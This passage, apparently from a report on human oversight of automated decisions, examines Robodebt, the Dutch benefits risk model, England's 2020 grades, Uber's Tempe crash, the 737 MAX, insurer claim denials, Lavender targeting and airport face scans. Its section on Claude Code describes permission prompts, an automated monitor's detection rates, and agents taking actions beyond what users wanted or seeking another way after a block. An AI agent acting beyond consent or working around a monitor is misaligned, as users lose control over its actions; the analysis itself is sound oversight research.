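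Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly income, while employers reported annual earnings to the tax office. If the two did not match, the Department of Human Services asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the annual figure, the software averaged the earnings over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

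Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income for them. Averaging her earnings over the year would assign $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The department would then demand that she repay some or all of her benefits.

The department had evidence of the problem before it launched the scheme. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The figure does not show how large the differences were, but someone needs to check a method whose results nearly always differ from manual calculations.

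### Whether staff checked the debts

Accounts of Robodebt differ on whether staff reviewed the debts, partly because the arrangements changed.

| Period | What staff did | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required pay details from employers | Seldom, and usually with the person's agreement |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Ran the new process by hand | When the person gave no better information |
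| From July 2016 | Dealt with enquiries and problems while the software ran most cases online | Automatic when the person gave no better information |
| From early 2017 | Completed a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging | In about 52% to 66% of debts from mid-2017 |

In 2016, most cases did not have even nominal oversight. The designers had deliberately removed the human check "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement", and the predicted savings depended on its removal. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

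The staff who remained could do little about errors. According to a whistle-blower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or an employer had already provided. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect. The Royal Commission saw the manual check that followed as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

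The minister responsible, Alan Tudge, introduced that check partly to improve the scheme and partly to repair its image. The department also suspended averaging for unfinished reviews until August 2017. After that, averaging still contributed to more than half of the debts. Someone now took part in each of these decisions, but the rules still let the department average a person's income when it had no better evidence. This later stage looks much more like nominal oversight than the 2016 version does.

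People could also ask for a review after they received a debt. Review officers had the authority to reconsider the debt but lacked the information to do it well. Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the Royal Commission that staff had no training in reviewing averaged debts and that he no longer received an explanation from the debt team. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that Baker found the basis of the debts "bizarre or magical".

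### Targets and warnings from staff

Senior managers measured the robodebt scheme's success by the number of completed reviews and the money saved. Karen Harfield, a general manager, learned around September 2016 that the department was averaging more people's incomes than it had intended. She testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more reviews, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022).

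Whether individual officers had quotas is less certain. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a contractor said managers demanded three finished reviews a day and 15 a week, but the department denied this. Three a day would leave about two and a half hours for each review, far more than the hypothetical caseworker's five minutes. A target for finished reviews can discourage checking even when there is plenty of time, because an officer who asked a former employer for payslips might wait weeks, while averaging would let her close the case that day.

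Several employees objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not gather enough information to establish a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then her directors. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who failed to engage with her concerns, according to the Royal Commission. Another employee, who testified as "Ms Smith", told managers that the debts might be wrong. The managers formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems.

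Managers also did not always pass on bad news. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed, so averaging would probably produce wrong debts on a large scale. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for Campbell, but a general manager decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether Campbell heard the results orally or whether staff were afraid to deliver them. Later inquiries into public servants' conduct found workplace cultures that discouraged "openness, curiosity, courage and collaboration", according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*.

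*More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes submissions in which some anonymous staff went further, claiming that frontline workers and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails because staff wrote them after the government had conceded the point in court.

### Legal advice that did not stop the scheme

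In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that officials would assess income as before, and Cabinet approved it.

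The next opportunity came in January 2017, when the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request. Meanwhile, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. Social Services gave him new advice that supported averaging "as a last resort" and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over, along with a false explanation of why the two differed. His April 2017 report found that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it for the next two years.

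The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services staff during the preparation of the 2015 proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. A manager can ignore good advice without being corrupt, so this finding does not show that the four handled the warnings well.

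Outsiders with the power to overrule the department could not stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, cancelled some debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful, but officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it.

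In 2019, two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The first case led the government to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November, the government conceded the second case and stopped raising debts solely by averaging income. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

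### The Dutch risk model and its reviewers

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, often over small mistakes. The government resigned over it in January 2021. One part of the affair involved a risk-scoring model. Unlike in Robodebt, staff made every decision about entitlement.

Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays the benefits, described the process in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored new and amended applications for rent and childcare benefits, and staff then reviewed those with the highest risk of errors. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them.

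The reviewers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in 30% to 40% of cases, which suggests they were not rubber-stamping the model's selections. But they could judge only the file, not how the model had chosen it. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that reviewers received no information about why an application had a high score. The agency's study found no data on nationality in the files it sampled, although the model had used nationality to select applications. A reviewer could therefore take part in a discriminatory process without seeing any sign of discrimination in the file.

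After an investigation, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in July 2020 that the agency's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that "we were misled several times", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €2.75 million. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma.

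The agency compared 1,200 of the selected applicants' applications with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that reviewers had also treated the selected applicants more harshly. Two outside professors validated the work, but this finding is a weak defence if the agency's other checks were harsh too. The study also did not assess whether the decisions were right, and the comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable.

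In its childcare sample, 221 of the applicants the model had selected did not fully answer a request for information, and the agency sent a reminder to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, it reminded 14 of 197 such applicants. When it sent no reminder, reviewers went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit. A second letter would have taken little time and might have spared some parents a wrong decision.

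About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected are officially recognised victims of the affair. The share is low partly because the compensation scheme covers childcare benefits, while most of the selected applications were for rent benefits. But many victims came to the agency's attention through group fraud investigations, so a better model would not have prevented the whole affair.

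In 2017 the agency's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. They permanently stopped using the risk model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

### England's exam grades in 2020

After England cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The formula relied on each school's past results, so a strong student at a school with weak results could be downgraded. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately.

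Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the formula. The Royal Statistical Society offered experts to help review the formula. Ofqual wanted them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the Society objected that this would stop them from commenting publicly on the chosen model for some time after the results came out.

A regulator has good reasons to keep a grading method confidential before results day, when schools might lobby for changes, but those reasons mostly disappear once students have their grades. An adviser who has no vote and cannot speak publicly can do nothing when the regulator rejects her advice. Students protested after A-level grades, which many need for university, came out on 13 August. Four days later, Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades and let students use their teachers' grades instead.

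Advisers with more power might not have saved the formula, because Ofqual also had to prevent grade inflation, and any method that did so would have lowered many predicted grades. But a group able to delay the results could at least have demanded a way to correct individual grades before students lost university places.

### Allegations about nH Predict

In the American dispute over nH Predict, employees allegedly had too little freedom to depart from the tool's predictions. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth Group, a large health insurer, used it through its subsidiary naviHealth for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

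The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They alleged that the company had used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and had disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. The news site STAT reported that managers had set a target to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an average over many patients, employees would have had more leeway in individual cases, though each long stay would still have counted against them.

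UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions, said it was a guide to the care a patient might need, and called the lawsuit meritless. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that the insurer's denial rate for post-hospital care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise fits the families' allegations but does not show that nH Predict caused it, because the insurer could also have changed other rules.

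In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. Internal instructions and personnel records would be the best evidence of how much freedom employees had.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Who held formal power | Who saw the problem | What stopped them | What stopped the system |
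|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Review officers over single debts, department heads and ministers over the scheme | Frontline staff, government lawyers and tribunal members | Savings targets, managers who dismissed warnings, and officials who concealed legal advice | Two court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice |
| Dutch risk model | Reviewers over single applications, agency managers over the model | The data protection authority, and a legal adviser in the wider affair | Reviewers did not know why the model chose a file, and managers ignored the legal adviser | Agency managers, because it did not comply with data protection law |
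| England's exam grades | Ofqual and ministers | Outside statisticians | No power over the formula, and confidentiality terms | Students' protests |
| nH Predict | The insurer | Families and some employees, according to the allegations | Targets and discipline, according to the allegations | The court had not stopped it as of February 2025 |

In the three cases that ended, the people closest to individual decisions did not stop the system. That pattern does not show how often overseers succeed, because governments order inquiries into disasters. If a benefits officer had spotted the flaw in averaging during a pilot and her manager had cancelled the project, there would have been no scandal to investigate. Inquiries also look back at events, and hindsight can make an ambiguous warning look obvious. They are much better evidence of how oversight fails, especially where emails from the time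 support the testimony.

### Whether more time, authority or protection would have helped

More time would have helped some of the Dutch applicants, because reviewers could have sent reminders or telephoned. It would not have shown those reviewers that nationality had influenced the selection. It also would have done little about Robodebt in 2016, when no one reviewed most debts.

More authority could have made a larger difference, depending on who held it. If Australian officers had had the power to refuse any debt based on averaging, they could have blocked more than half of all debts from mid-2017. But they would have been rejecting the policy itself, and managers who needed the savings would have had a strong reason to take that power away. The tribunal had full authority over each case, but its decisions did not stop the department from using the method. When every output has the same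 legal defect, someone needs the power to suspend the system.

Protection from reprisal might have kept "Ms Smith" in her job dealing with debts and encouraged colleagues to speak up. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, protection would matter most in that case, because employees could have approved longer stays without risking dismissal. But Taylor's warnings reached the head of her department without any new protection, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Protecting dissenters leads to more warnings, but these help only if someone is required to respond to them.

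The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme aimed most of its 57 recommendations at levels above frontline staff. It recommended attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important tribunal decisions and requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. For frontline staff, it recommended genuine consultation and better ways to give feedback, but it did not recommend giving them the power to hold back a doubtful debt or protecting them from reprisal. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some of them only in principle.

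This emphasis suits a scheme that was unlawful from the start. It also avoids blaming junior staff for a policy they did not choose, which would make them what Elish called a moral crumple zone. But a lawful system can still get individual cases wrong. Under the recommendations, an officer who found such an error could give feedback, but the person affected would still receive the debt.

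## Systems that act too fast or too often for human review

An officer who doubted a Robodebt notice had days or weeks to act on the doubt, but other overseers have only seconds. Sometimes events leave too little time for even one decision, as when a car is about to hit someone. In other jobs, each decision could wait, but one person has to make too many of them. An employer can ease the second problem by hiring more reviewers or slowing the work. Extra staff don't help with the first, because the driver would have no more time to brake.

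### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an onboard camera.

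| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier movements at each switch | Looked down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
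| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, then held back braking for one second without an alert | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when she took the wheel | Steered left at 39 mph |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They had also limited how hard the software could brake. If braking within that limit could not prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The engineers relied on the operator to deal with such emergencies.

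This could hardly work, given the time inequality in the earlier discussion of what an overseer needs. Because a car takes time to stop, the deadline for preventing the crash came before the impact. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake fully about two seconds before reaching the pedestrian. That estimate looks cautious, because at the braking rate police measured on that road, the car would have stopped in about 70 feet, a distance it covered in about 1.1 seconds at its travelling speed. With either deadline, an operator who waited for the alert was too late. Even if the software had sounded the alert when it recognised the emergency, she would have had at most a tenth of a second to start braking.

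The pedestrian was within a driver's normal field of view from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a curve. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and respond, and concluded that this was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator could therefore have responded in time only by watching the road constantly and acting without being prompted.

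She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

The operator broke the company's rules, but Uber could have expected that some operators would stop watching. It had installed cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. About five months before the crash, it had also removed the second employee from each car, so the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice the phone.

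Uber later brought back the second person in the car and added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing over a safety concern. These changes help people watch the road, but they do little to help a driver intervene in the last second before a crash.

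Automatic braking is a better safeguard than a human where no human could react in time. For such emergencies, Uber let the software brake even if it could only soften the collision. It also kept Volvo's own emergency braking on, which it had previously disabled to avoid radar interference. When a British testing organisation recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

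### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires knowledge. The first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that the operator's contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

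The operator also gets less practice, because people learn a process by controlling it and seeing the results. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about the paper, quotes Bainbridge's point that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

The Tempe car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and its operator had been streaming the show throughout, so fading attention cannot fully explain what she did. She may have stopped expecting to be needed, and a rest break would not have changed that. Research cited by the NTSB also found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system seldom fails.

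### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were paying attention and had switches that could stop the automatic system, but airline pilots did not learn that the system existed until after the first of two fatal crashes.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the plane's horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Pilots could also disconnect the tail's motor with two cutout switches, but they then had to adjust the tail by hand. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which a faulty reading triggered MCAS.

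| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident on the same plane | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches and adjusted the tail by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Countered two movements and used the cutout switches, but seem to have reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact | All 157 people on board died |

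Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and act immediately. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gave a reaction time of four seconds. But the House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes for Congress, found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its airline customers about this result.

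Even the simulator made the task easier than on a real flight, because Boeing reproduced the movement of the tail but not the faulty sensor that could cause it. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. In terms of the inequality, Boeing had left out most of the time needed to notice and decide.

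More time might not have saved Lion Air 610, whose crew fought MCAS for six minutes without knowing what was wrong. Indonesia's investigators found that the flight manual and crew training had no information about MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post. The crew on the previous flight had used the cutout switches without that information, so the switches were a real option. But a plane's designers can't reasonably assume that every crew will work this out.

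Knowing about the switches was not always enough either, because in an emergency that worsens quickly, the correct action can come too late to solve the problem by itself. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the switches and leave them in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the plane was already badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls.

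Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737, and to cover extra training costs. The House committee estimated the potential cost at nearly $400 million. According to the summary of a 2013 meeting at Boeing, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training.

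The assumed reaction time also affected the safety requirements for equipment, procedures and training, which depend on a failure's hazard category. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* lists it among the factors that put an MCAS failure in the "major" category, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing had in effect counted the pilots as a safeguard without showing that they could act as one.

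The MCAS case supports Green's claim that the promise of human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable, because Boeing's safety assessment included its assumption about pilots. There is little other direct evidence for this claim. However, the case does not show that Boeing would have designed MCAS differently if it had classified the failure as more serious.

The EDPS also attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to "overreliance on automation". The phrase describes the crews poorly, since they repeatedly fought the automatic system. It better fits Boeing's reliance on a single sensor.

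### Claims that doctors sign in batches

Health insurers face no such deadline when they refuse to pay for a test. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. An algorithm flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches, according to the excerpt published by Consumer Action (2023).

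The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims at a time. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the description of its review process was incorrect. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes.

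If the figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. At five minutes per claim, the time the hypothetical caseworker has, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the two months. That would have been expensive but possible. The company chose how many doctors to assign to these claims, whereas the Tempe operator ran out of time because of the car's speed.

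Some of the denials may have been correct despite an average review time of 1.2 seconds, because some coverage rules are simple enough for software to apply correctly. Green's scheme would allow software to do most of that work. If it does, the insurer should tell patients that software made the decision. A doctor's signature suggests medical judgement, and patients who believe a doctor has considered their case may be less likely to appeal. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill, typically a few hundred dollars, rather than go to the trouble of appealing.

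Cigna's own account suggests that an insurer could divide the work better by approving straightforward claims automatically and having doctors read the files of patients whose claims it might refuse. A wrong automatic approval costs the insurer money but does not deprive a patient of care. The allegations about nH Predict differ from the Cigna case because they concern employees' freedom to disagree rather than how much time they had.

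Content moderators can face a similar volume. In 2017 *The Guardian* reported that Facebook moderators often had ten seconds to make a decision. At that speed, a moderator working eight hours without a break would review 2,880 posts. A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, so a quick first decision does less harm if a proper appeal soon follows, but an appeal is little use if a moderator overlooks a credible threat of violence.

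### AI agents that ask permission

AI agents have made the volume problem familiar to programmers. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked the user to approve each of these actions.

Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

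Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these, or 13.6%. An automated check, which uses another AI model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

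The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the detection rate from 89.0% for the automated check alone to 89.6%, but a person would have had to respond to every request.

The experiment probably exaggerates human carelessness somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also sells the product, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive. Still, the decline during a session fits what Bainbridge wrote about monitoring, and other evidence supports the experiment's result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because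 users chose their own settings and an AI model graded the harm.

By June 2026, many users had stopped approving each action, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests. In earlier data, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that this share rises to more than 40% as users gain experience, and The Decoder puts the higher level at around 750 sessions.

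Experienced users also interrupted the agent slightly more often. They had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. Over three months in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent's longest unattended stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. These were extreme cases, but a person who returns after 45 minutes may find the agent has already taken hundreds of actions.

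### What designers offer instead of constant approval

Anthropic's alternative combines several ways of reducing the number of human decisions:

- **Limits set in advance.** Users and administrators can list trusted destinations for data and actions that the agent must never take. The default rules cover such things as deleting cloud storage or disabling security logs.
- **Review of only the risky actions.** The agent can read files without approval. Commands that could do serious damage go to the automated check.
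- **Reversible steps.** The agent can edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers' version control software lets them inspect and undo the changes.
- **Automated checks that report to a person.** After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is available, the process ends.

As a rough example of how much this could reduce the load, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. A person who had to approve all 1,000 would probably catch none or one of the dangerous actions at the testers' detection rate. The automated check would block four or five, along with about four harmless actions if it kept the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' work. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would have about eight to consider, which leaves time to think about each.

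Anthropic's product sends most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. This saves time, but the user may never see the blocked actions, and so may not learn that the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous. A daily summary of blocked actions would be an easy remedy.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

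Those errors matter for human determination because the software is estimating what a person would have decided. It enforces a human decision when it blocks an action the user has specifically prohibited, but when the user's wishes are unclear and it lets an action through, it substitutes its own estimate for a human decision.

Asking people to approve a plan before the agent starts may preserve more of their judgement than asking them to approve each action. In Anthropic's "Plan Mode", users can review and edit the whole plan, and can still interrupt the agent while it carries the plan out. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They evidently think harder about plans, though they may reject one because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. A plan also can't list every later action, so approving it does not settle what the agent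 should do when something unexpected happens.

Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's Recommendation allows people to choose to rely on AI and cede control in limited contexts. A programmer who deliberately sets an agent's limits is making that choice. The case is less clear when a company changes the default and supplies the rules, because many users never look at their settings. Anthropic made the automated check the default for several plans in August 2026 and let users opt out. Its engineers now make some of the choices that users used to make, or at least used to approve, often without reviewing them.

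Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is compatible with its testers' poor results, because examining one important change a day is a different task from responding to the fiftieth request of the afternoon. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity that organisations must explicitly assign, and a programmer clicking "approve" to get back to work barely fits that definition.

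### Target checks in Gaza and the weapons talks

A cursory approval can do the most harm in military targeting. Under paragraph 36, life and death decisions should not, as a rule, be ceded to AI systems. In April 2024, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Their sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, even though officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

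The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the criteria in international law and military directives.

The military described what analysts are required to do, while the officer described what he did, so both accounts could be true of the same office. Unnamed sources are hard to check, and one officer's habits may not be typical. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, what they looked at and how many targets they rejected would be much better evidence than either account.

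If the officer's description is accurate, a human approved each strike but could hardly have corrected the system's errors. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly identified as a militant. This approval would satisfy the wording of paragraph 36 at most, since a person made the final decision but had no independent reason to believe the system was right.

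The 20 seconds also seem to reflect the number of targets more than a need for speed. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide, but there is usually time to check a name on a target list properly. The target may move in the meantime, and commanders may lose a military opportunity, but a careful decision is still possible.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to *The Science Diplomat*. The United States had proposed a path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that two days later, UN Secretary-General António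 Guterres called for action against weapons that make autonomous decisions.

A rule that required only human approval of each target would permit the 20-second check. To prevent such a check, the drafters would have to specify what the person must know and verify, or limit how many targets one person may approve in a given time.

### When people can decide in advance

Setting limits in advance is a fair substitute for human review when nobody could act in time and a machine can measure whether the limit applies. Emergency braking meets both conditions. Engineers can decide without time pressure how close an obstacle must be before the car brakes, test the rule on a closed track and change it if the car brakes too often. A ship's defence against incoming missiles could also qualify if commanders restrict where and when it operates and keep civilian aircraft out of the area.

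Deciding earlier does not guarantee a good decision. Uber's engineers chose the one-second pause and the braking limit, and Boeing's chose to let one sensor trigger MCAS. Both teams had far more time to decide than the operator or the pilots did. A mistake in a rule set in advance is also more dangerous in one respect, because it affects every car or plane that uses the software.

Someone therefore has to reconsider the limits when the system changes, and a human decision about one version should not automatically apply to a more powerful one. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS much greater authority over the plane. The FAA officials who evaluated pilot training had considered an earlier, weaker version, and they did not learn of the change until after the Lion Air crash.

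Limits work less well when a decision depends on facts about one person. No general rule can settle in advance whether a particular man in Gaza is a combatant, or whether a claimant concealed income on purpose. Commanders and officials can set rules of evidence, but someone still has to apply them to each case. If reviewers have too little time only because the organisation has assigned too few of them, it should add staff or make fewer decisions.

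The benefits office could use both approaches. Suppose 30 of the caseworker's 90 daily recommendations are to stop a benefit. The office could let the software continue the other 60 payments automatically, within limits set by managers, and have her review only the 30. She would have 15 minutes for each, more than the 12.5 she needs for a proper check, so she could examine each claim before the office cut anyone off. However, some people would receive money they were not entitled to, and auditors would have to sample the automatic payments to find out how many.

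## Whether affected people and institutions can refuse

Giving the caseworker 15 minutes per claim does not help a claimant who wants a person to handle her claim from the start, or an office that wants to stop using the software. UNESCO's standard for affected people, that they can "effectively refuse", covers only systems that imitate humans or animals. It therefore does not apply to an airport camera or to software that ranks job applications, but it is a good test for both. Someone can refuse effectively only if she knows that a system is in use and that she may decline it, a person is available to do the job instead, and she can bear the delay or trouble.

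### Face scans at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security checks at US airports, photographs travellers and compares each picture with the person's identity document. The agency describes the scans as optional. If a traveller declines, an officer checks the document by eye. By May 2025 the cameras were in more than 250 airports, and the agency planned to expand to over 430.

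*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) reports a survey by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harms from AI. The survey drew 420 responses about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Only four travellers said an officer had asked aloud for their consent, and 44.5% said they saw a sign about the right to decline.

| What happened | Travellers |
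|---|---|
| Asked to decline and succeeded | 195 |
| Asked and did not succeed | 29 |
| Asked, but were unsure of the result | 13 |
| Did not ask, because they did not know they could | 83 |
| Did not ask, because the scan happened first | 48 |
| Did not ask, because they felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Did not ask, and named no obstacle | 8 |

Of the 237 people who asked, 82% succeeded. That rate leaves out the 166 who met an obstacle before they could ask. Some of them would have accepted the scan anyway, but the survey can't show how many.

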